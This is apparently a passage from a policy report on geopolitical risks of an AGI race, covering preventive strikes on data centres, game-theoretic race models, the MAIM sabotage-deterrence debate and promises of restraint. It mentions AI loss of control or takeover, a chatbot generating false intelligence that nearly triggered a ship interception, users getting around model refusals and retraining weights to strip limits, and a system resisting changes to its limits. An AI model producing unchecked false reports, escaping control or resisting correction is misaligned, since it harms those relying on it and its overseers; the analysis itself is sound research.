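Uncertainty about the size and timing of a danger could make war more or less likely. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

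Role-playing games offer a little evidence about which effect is stronger. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies, and found that AI races were destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI when they thought they were falling behind. But the players had accepted the premise that such AI was possible, and nobody would die if they chose badly. The games are therefore better evidence of what leaders who believed in such AI might try than of how often real leaders would try it.

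A state can make an attack less attractive by spreading its computing over many protected sites, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race. In the rough calculation, these measures lower the chance that a strike works. But they also protect a state that is trying to dominate the others, so rivals might attack before the work is finished.

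### One state past the threshold

Katzke and Futerman think a strike would have to come before superintelligence exists. They reason that if rivals could still deter its owner afterwards, the superintelligence would not have given the owner a decisive advantage. But the owner may need time to turn the AI's designs into weapons, and during that time its rivals could still do it great harm.

A strike by the laggards would achieve less in this period. A finished AI system is a set of files that its owner can copy to other sites, so bombing the data centre that trained it would not destroy it. Bombing would only reduce the hardware available to run it, so the laggards might do better to steal a copy.

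The leader, meanwhile, has more reason to attack than it had before. Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader now knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, whereas a state that is behind has more to fear but may still wonder whether the claims about AGI are exaggerated. The leader also knows from experience what a successful project looks like, and it can use its AI to find and disable a rival's project.

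The rough calculation shows how these advantages could outweigh a weaker motive. Suppose that if the leader lost its monopoly, there would again be an even chance of the rival exploiting its new strength, but the leader would lose 60 instead of 100 if it did. A strike with an 80 per cent chance of working is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24. If AI has also improved the leader's defences and cyberweapons enough to cut the risk of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 4, the expected harm is 20, so the leader attacks. If the risk is still 10 per cent, the expected harm is 50 and the leader holds back.

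The risk of nuclear retaliation is probably the main reason to think such a war unlikely. The leader may also have safer ways to stay ahead, such as refusing to sell chips. America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence that a leader would hold back.

American analysts are already considering when the leading country might use force to stop a rival. CNAS advises the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its study suggests that the options should include striking Chinese data centres if China seems about to develop AGI first, even before the system exists.

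### One state consolidating

In the last phase, the leader makes its superiority permanent. It could hardly do so in secret, so rivals would be much less uncertain about what it was doing. Raids on a few buildings would no longer help them. They would depend on their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AI could take this ability away, but the rivals might not share his doubt.

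Even then, a deliberate nuclear attack on the leader would usually be suicidal. A frightened government would more likely try to protect its ability to retaliate. It might move missiles out of their bases, allow commanders to fire without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. These steps would make accidental war more likely.

Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every two years. If its officers act on one false alarm in a thousand, the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.05 per cent a year. If fear of a disarming strike made them act on one in fifty, the risk would be 1 per cent a year.

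In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. An officer who expected a disarming strike to begin with a cyberattack and only a few visible missiles would not have that reason to dismiss a similar warning.

The leader would see its rivals putting their forces on alert and might conclude that they were about to attack. Both sides would then have a preemptive motive to strike as well as a preventive one. This phase is probably the most dangerous per month, but the world would reach it only if no earlier war had stopped the leader, no rival had caught up, and the leader had chosen to continue.

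### Misjudged power and false alarms

Governments would often not know which phase they were in. They can count an opponent's aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI in the same way, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about which of them was stronger.

If both sides are too optimistic about winning, they may find no deal that satisfies them. In the earlier example, two states disputed a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from fighting. Together they would want at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide.

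Secret cyberattacks make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. The opponent could not easily warn the state off, because proof of the intrusion would let the state fix the weakness.

The danger would be greater in a crisis, when officials have to decide quickly and AI systems are supplying them with huge amounts of information. Some of that information might be propaganda, perhaps from a third country that wanted the two sides to fight.

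An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how a false report can start a military operation. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which follows CNN's account.

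Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the armed forces had made plans to intercept the ship, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin.

Biddle argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the mistake could have led to human extinction. But boarding a cargo ship does not always start a war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and its navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but neither country fired a shot.

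The 2026 incident had no connection with a bid for supremacy, and people have made similar mistakes without AI. It is still worrying that one analyst's query got so far before anyone checked it. If the report had claimed that China was weeks away from being able to disarm the United States, officials would have had a stronger reason to hurry and fewer ways to check the claim than in the actual incident, when they could have inspected a ship.

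### Whether speed would help

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. Governments might therefore do better to get through this period quickly. In her view, a faster and more open race would give them a shared understanding of the risks. AGI might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

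Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the problem, because companies and governments that are racing neglect safety and security, and the consequences grow worse as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Both could be right about what they describe, since the total risk depends on how long the period lasts and how dangerous each year is. Suppose the uncertain period would last ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war in each. The chance of war over the whole period is

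1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If racing shortens the period to three years but raises the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total becomes

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5 per cent.

Speed would reduce the risk only if the yearly chance of war stayed below about 3.3 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that Kreps's argument holds only if racing shortens the period without making each year much more dangerous.

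Kreps relies on openness for this, but openness is hard to combine with racing, because a leader that shows rivals its progress makes it easier for them to copy its work or choose targets. The editors of the collection think the disagreement depends partly on whether competition would make governments less open.

Openness also helps with information problems but not with commitment problems, so Kreps's argument is stronger when several states are close competitors than when one is about to win.

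### Why states might race anyway

Game theory can explain why governments might keep racing even if they understood all this. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10, and if both race they have equal chances of winning. Racing by either state also brings a probability p of a catastrophe worth −100 to each state, whoever causes it. One state's expected payoffs are as follows.

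| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| The state races | 10 − 100p | −100p |

If the rival races, the state does better by racing too, whatever the value of p, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. If the rival holds back, the state does better by racing only when p is below 10 per cent.

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, each would hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and they think superintelligence presents one. If so, a way for states to check on one another could be enough to stop the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need some penalty for cheating.

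The "suicide region" model, published in December 2025, extends this reasoning to the choice of when to deploy AGI. States can wait while the technology becomes safer, but a state that waits too long loses the prize. A catastrophe would harm a state equally whether it went first or second, so the harm cancels out when the state compares the two options, as in the right-hand column of the table. Both states therefore deploy early, even when they expect to be worse off than if neither had. Smaller disasters along the way do not slow them down, because the prize is as large as before.

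In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. But the threat of punishment is weaker if one side might win so decisively that there is no next round.

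The results improve when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Such risks can create conditions for cooperation on preventing the technology's spread. Raising p above 10 per cent has a similar effect in the table.

These games can't show how likely a war is, because their results follow from the payoffs and moves the modeller chooses. They do suggest that who would suffer from a catastrophe matters a great deal. An escaped AI might harm everyone, but a preventive attack would fall first on the state that was racing. Suppose racing gave a state an extra 15 per cent chance of suffering an attack that would reduce its payoff by 100. If its rival was racing, the state would still gain 10 by joining in, before counting the risk of attack. But its expected loss from an attack would be 15, so it would do better to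 hold back.

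## Whether threats of sabotage can block a bid for dominance

A state that expects to be attacked if it races for dominance has a reason to hold back, even when its rival is racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this reasoning in March 2025. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

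*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and that it might also lose control of the AI. Either would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, none will attempt such a project.

The rivals would start with the mildest measures. They might spy on the project and secretly interfere with it, then launch open cyberattacks, and strike data centres or power supplies only if nothing else worked. Each step up this "escalation ladder" would warn the target and leave it time to negotiate. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the ladder as far as nuclear weapons, but thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe measures than the mild ones.

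Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer MAIM's critics and describe how to keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war. They propose that governments discuss which activities would prompt them to attack, and let each other check the location of advanced chips and inspect data centres. Governments would also avoid protecting their own projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to last some years, until states can adopt one they can verify more reliably.

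Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, and China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

### A forecast and a recommendation

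In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that the original proposal did not make clear whether states will behave this way or whether they should. Delaney's later essay separates the two claims. The forecast is that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should try to bring this about, because the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each able to stop the other.

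A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's post bases the forecast on how companies build AI now, in a few enormous, poorly secured data centres. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even after they learn how to hide or protect them. Someone could accept the forecast but reject the recommendation, and conclude, for example, that the United States should fortify its data centres before China attacks them.

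To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race to superintelligence. Suppose a future dominated by the United States is worth 100, a future shared with China is worth 90, and a nuclear war or an AI takeover is worth 0. If racing gives an even chance of keeping the AI under control, its expected value is 50. If a slowdown raises that chance to 70 per cent, its expected value is 63. Enforcing the slowdown through threats is then better than racing only if it carries less than about a 21 per cent risk of nuclear war.

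On these figures, someone who thought the extra time would make no difference to control would accept no risk of war. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives a reason to doubt that the time would help much. Researchers could use it to make AI safer, but governments that expected sabotage might train their systems to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. The paper leaves open which effect would be larger.

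### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the forecast into three premises, with China as the state that might attack. The first is that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney gives this premise a probability of about 70 per cent. China's spies are probably good enough to follow American progress, but many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

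The second premise is that China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability at about 60 per cent, reasoning that governments will take great risks to protect their sovereignty, but that China would fear retaliation and might hope to catch up instead. The third premise, which Delaney also puts at about 60 per cent, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but its leaders might not want to look weak.

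Delaney multiplies the three figures:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney presents 25 per cent as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise, as Delaney defines it, already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China has attacked and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not calculate this figure, but most of the risk of war comes from this outcome.

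The estimate also leaves out cases where fear of an attack deters the United States. China would then not need to attack, and the second premise would be false.

Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent", yet states the second and third as each conditional on the premises before it. If the figures are conditional, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are independent. However, Delaney also expects China's decision to depend on how it thinks the United States will respond, which is easy to forget when choosing the third figure.

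Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the American government would back down. China can partly tell whether it would, so it attacks with probability 0.8 if the government would back down and 0.3 if it would not. The overall chance of an attack, given the first premise, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, as in Delaney's estimate. But four-fifths of the attacks fall on a government that backs down. The chance of attack followed by retreat rises from 25 to 34 per cent, and the chance of attack followed by refusal falls from 17 to 8 per cent.

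Dependence could also work the other way if a government that would back down foresees this and never races, because China would then mostly attack governments determined to resist. The danger therefore depends heavily on how well each side can judge the other's resolve. All these figures come from one analyst's judgement, so they are more useful for showing how the steps of the argument connect than for predicting a war.

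### Knowing when to strike

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without human help, would clearly justify disruption.

They add that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be. Rivals still seem reluctant to test the limit.

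Delaney considers even a recursion a matter of degree, and a laboratory could hand its research over to AI a little at a time. The comparison with cyberattacks makes MAIM look easier than it is. A government gives up very little by staying well away from another country's power grid, but staying well away from advanced AI might mean giving up economic growth, new medicines and military strength. It would be tempted to go as close to the limit as it dared, which makes a vague limit more dangerous.

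Rivals also need to know how far a project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

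False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large project in twenty is close to a recursion, and spies flag nine in ten of those projects but also one in ten of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 that were close and 95 that were not. About two-thirds of the attacks based on these reports would be mistakes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would lead governments to accept inspections that they would otherwise have little reason to allow. Both points have some force, but a government that has promised to attack under certain conditions will find it harder to wait for better evidence once it receives a report that they have been met. Inspections would improve the evidence, though inspectors who learned how a project was progressing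 might also learn where it was most vulnerable.

### Whether sabotage would work

The critics also doubt that an attacker could do enough damage. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

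Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced projects still need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hiding or fortifying all this would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on research.

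Threats of sabotage are a good answer to a bid for dominance for the next few years, but a weaker one later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the need for enormous data centres, and that bombing a site does not stop people elsewhere from improving the algorithms and chips. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI but probably not halt it permanently.

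Better security could also remove the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which are secret interference and cyberattacks. An AI company might use its own systems to find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit. If the lower steps stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable. They add that cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states skilled at cyberwarfare.

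Even a conventional missile strike might not be a safe middle step for China. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American officers who saw missiles coming towards a data centre in Virginia might reasonably fear that they were nuclear.

People who want MAIM to work therefore have a reason to favour weak security. According to Delaney, the policies that would follow from preferring MAIM to a race include building data centres in remote places and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. But if a rival government can break into a project, others may be able to break in and steal the model. The original strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is hard to do while leaving projects open to sabotage.

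### Retaliation and the cost of being stopped

In 2018 the American government said in a review of its nuclear policy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that such warnings could deter sabotage. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a rival disrupts the project whenever it seems threatening. They say it does not depend on attribution either, because a company that fears sabotage has reason to be careful even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the complaint that a saboteur might not be able to strike back after an attack, but not the worry that the target of the sabotage might. Secrecy would help the saboteur escape retaliation, but a target that doesn't know who attacked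 it, or why, can't tell what it must do to prevent the next attack.

Sabotage may also be too weak a penalty to deter a state. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project voluntarily as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and a rival can stop it with probability *s*. The state expects

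100(1 − *s*) − 10,

so it goes ahead unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work. If sabotage would also start a conflict that cost the state another 100, it expects

100(1 − *s*) − 100*s* − 10,

and it gives up once *s* is above 45 per cent. In this example the fear of a wider war does much of the deterring. Measures that make sabotage less bloody, such as building data centres far from cities, would make rivals readier to use it but would also make it less frightening.

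*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which contains the "suicide region" model, shows why nuclear weapons deter more strongly. A state considering a nuclear first strike attacks only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the harm from a failed strike and I is the cost of acting in any case. With I at 10 and π at one half, the prize must be worth more than 120 if D is 100, and more than 1,020 if D is 1,000. The model has no equivalent of D for the winner of an AGI race, because it assumes that the loser is too completely dominated to retaliate. MAIM's proponents want to impose the penalty earlier, while rivals can still do so.

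Hendrycks and Khoja think threats would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to divert money from research to defence, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their most severe threats for a recursion. If it ignored the warnings and fortified its project, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

The United States would probably be more willing to accept a slowdown if China slowed down too. Delaney expects escalation if China sabotages American projects while rushing ahead with its own, since sabotage can help win a race as well as stop one. Even a bargain between the two might not satisfy Russia, which has a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

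### The incentive to sprint

Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent them from attacking. This would give the state a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to strike early, when they had the least evidence. MAIM could therefore cause the race and the preventive attack it is meant to prevent.

The objection is strongest if the last stage is short. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. If it proved faster, they would set the limit earlier, at activities that leave a wider margin of safety. But earlier limits would cover research that looked more ordinary, so a government would find it harder to justify attacking a rival for crossing them.

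Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials recognise what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about the period before attitudes change, because MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A company that had never taken the threat seriously might cross a limit without realising that another country was prepared to fight over it.

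### The American proposal for an exercise

In most discussions of MAIM, China is the saboteur. CNAS reversed the roles in August 2026 when it proposed an exercise on intervening to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS also recommended that the United States and China set up diplomatic channels on AI and put AGI on the agenda.

Some press coverage went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, sums up the idea as simply bombing Chinese data centres "to smithereens" and writes that the study assumes AGI is inevitable. CNAS proposed an exercise rather than an attack, and explicitly declined to judge whether AGI will emerge. The headline does have a basis, since Wilkins quotes a remark that conventional munitions can destroy data centres and a suggestion that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

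The story reached Chinese readers within days. 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026; "'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres") lists diplomacy and espionage as well as strikes among the options. It also reports that the study's author, Jacob Stokes, wants American agencies to start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

The phrase "extremely reckless" comes from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argues that openly discussing strikes creates hostility. It quotes no Chinese official, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would react.

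A threat can deter only if the other side knows how to avoid the punishment. Readers of this coverage learned that some Americans were thinking about strikes, but not what China would have to avoid doing to prevent them. A private exercise could help American officials discover how dangerous intervention would be. Publicity about the exercise, without a statement of what would trigger an attack, might mainly persuade China to hide its data centres.

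### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, is meant to prepare the United States to withstand the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, not to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. An enemy would then have less to gain from attacking, and American leaders would have less reason to attack first.

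The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. When the superpowers put missiles in submarines, for example, neither had to fire quickly for fear of losing all its weapons. Mazarr thinks MAIM does the opposite, because it has both sides constantly prepare to strike first. Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines hardened and dispersed AI infrastructure with better intelligence, mutual promises not to attack AI projects, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

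This alternative relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. No country would then gain absolute power in a single moment, and those behind would have time to respond. RAND suggested in July 2026 that a modest advantage in resilience might let a country that had lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later.

If progress is that gradual, there is little need for MAIM. If it is sudden, well-protected data centres will not reassure a state that expects to lose its ability to retaliate. Its safety would depend more on submarines, mobile missiles and secure communications, which Fearon expects states to be able to protect. Mazarr's call for continued investment also has a weakness, since two countries determined not to fall behind may each think the other is racing to get ahead.

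MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want the projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, because a fortified project could be preparing a bid for dominance, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that can withstand attack, because vulnerable projects invite it. A rival would have little reason to object if the United States protected its hospitals, power grid and missile submarines, none of which would help the country build a superintelligence. Data centres are harder to separate from AI development, because the same building may train the next model and run software that hospitals and banks depend on.

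## Whether a leading power can credibly promise restraint

A rival that could not tell what a data centre was for might still leave it alone if it trusted the owner. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could earn that trust. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if its AI made doing so easy. It could still become far richer and stronger than everyone else.

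The promised restraint would therefore remove only the worst of what a rival fears. Even a rival that was sure of surviving might expect worse terms in every later bargain, and in Fearon's model that can be reason enough to fight.

Patell and Guest think the promise would serve the United States' own interests. A preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won, and during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. The promise would also have to cover private companies, because foreign governments may not distinguish them from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed humans at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

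### Why rivals would doubt it

One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do once AI had freed it from most outside pressure, and today's penalties might no longer matter to it. A fine equal to 5 per cent of a country's yearly output would hurt now, but if AI multiplied that output by ten, the same fine would be half a per cent of it.

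The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden characteristics. Here it means how much a state would want to use its dominance against others. Most models keep the type fixed, but it can change when elections replace governments or people in office change their minds. Rivals may also expect overwhelming power to corrupt whoever holds it, and no official has a record of behaving well with that much power.

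*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why threats are easier to believe than reassurances. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger, but one that cooperates now may be doing so only because it is weak. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, and American observers could not tell whether it accepted them or was biding its time. If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, Chinese observers would have the same difficulty interpreting American good behaviour.

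### Making a broken promise expensive

Governments try to make their words believable through costly signals, actions that a dishonest state would be reluctant to take. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies these signals by whether the state bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the state does afterward. Scholars had mostly studied the four resulting kinds as ways to make threats credible, and Patell and Guest adapt them to promises of restraint.

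A state ties its hands when it does something that will harm it later only if it breaks its word. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that voters and allies would punish a breach.

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader promises restraint, and the rival then fights or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now, the rival would lose 100 if subordinated, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominance. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 10, an aggressive leader still gains 40 by breaking it, so it does. A rival that thinks there is a 50% chance the leader is aggressive expects to lose 50 by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it fights.

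If the penalty is 60, even an aggressive leader would lose by breaking the promise, so the rival can safely wait. The condition is

m ≥ V,

where m is the penalty and V is what an aggressive leader would gain from dominance. A large enough penalty makes the promise believable without revealing anything about the leader, because both types make the promise and both keep it.

The penalty for breaking the promise would expose an aggressive leader only if it were so large that the leader would rather fight at once than make the promise. Patell and Guest show that this is possible if the leader also fears losing an unused advantage when its rival catches up. Suppose the leader counts that danger as a loss of 30. With a penalty of 60, it would make the promise and then break it, because it would lose 10 by breaking it and 30 by keeping it. With a penalty above 70, it would prefer a war now to either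 keeping or breaking the promise, so it would refuse to promise. The rival would then recognize the leader as aggressive and attack, so using the promise to identify an aggressor would start the war that restraint is meant to prevent.

Damage to a leader's reputation would seldom be a large enough penalty to deter the leader from breaking a promise of restraint. According to Yoder, the public tends to punish leaders more for concessions than for toughness, and experiments have found that it punishes broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment with a more encouraging result. Other countries normally punish a state for a broken promise in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

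The gain from dominance might also be smaller than rivals fear. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that allows victory without heavy losses. A confrontation with China could divert resources from very fast economic growth, and it would endanger American cities if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

### Payments that an aggressor would match

Sunk costs are losses that a state accepts now and cannot recover, whatever it does later. A leader might scrap expensive weapons that it could replace in a few years. In the example, a restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war that would leave it 20 worse off. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 70, because avoiding war would also protect its chance to gain 50. It could therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained leader was willing to make.

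Installment costs, which are future payments that a state commits to making whatever it does, have the same weakness. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which is expensive to build and then costs, by a rough estimate, $260 million a year to maintain. A leader trying to show restraint might instead fund many years of research on making AI systems obey limits on their use, but an aggressive leader would do the same until it was ready to attack.

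Reducible costs are payments that a state makes now and can partly offset later by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that threatens war may build bomb shelters, which will save lives if it fights. To show restraint, a leading power would need to get its money back by not attacking, as with a refundable deposit. Like the penalty for a broken promise, the deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance, but it does not depend on angry voters. In Patell and Guest's model, if the rival attacks anyway, the leading power loses its deposit and also has to fight a war.

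Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each made a state more credible when its cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that members of Israel's parliament, like the public, judged a state more resolved if it had tied its hands or sunk costs. These experiments suggest people respond to costly signals roughly as the theory predicts, but neither tested a promise from a state that others might soon be unable to punish.

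A change of government could undo a promise that was sincere when a state made it. In another of Patell and Guest's models, a rival waits only if

p ≤ c / L,

where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c is the cost of war and L is the rival's loss from subordination. With the earlier numbers, the limit is 20 per cent. If the chance of such a change were 3 per cent a year, the total would pass that limit in the eighth year. This matters mainly when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, since a penalty of 60 would restrain the next president as well. But the next president might also value dominance at more than 60.

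### Taking the option away

A leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lacked the most dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or systems that had these abilities but refused to use them to threaten other states' survival, even when their operators asked.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. Users have often found ways around the limits, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply retrain the model to remove them. Even reliable limits on weapons design would not be enough, because an AI that refused to design a weapon might still discover a material or manufacturing method that engineers could use to build one. To prevent that, the developer would have to block much useful research.

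Rivals would need to know that the systems they had seen obeyed the limits and that no others existed. Inspectors might have to learn secrets that would help their own country catch up just to check the known systems, and they would have to track most of the large-scale computing in the United States to rule out hidden ones.

The guarantee would also have to survive when AI systems designed their successors. If each new generation had a 95 per cent chance of inheriting it intact, the chance of it lasting ten generations would be about 60 per cent. A system that resisted any change to its limits could preserve them for longer, but it would be harder to correct if its developers had made a mistake. Someone could also use the same method to make malicious aims permanent. A foreclosure guarantee is the only measure that could completely reassure a rival, but Patell and Guest are not sure it would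 be desirable even if it were possible.

### What the United States could do soon

Diplomats could offer assurances immediately, but private assurances are weak evidence of restraint because a government that didn't intend to keep them could give them just as easily. Regular talks are more useful because they help rivals notice whether a new government has different aims and help American officials find out whether rivals believe their assurances.

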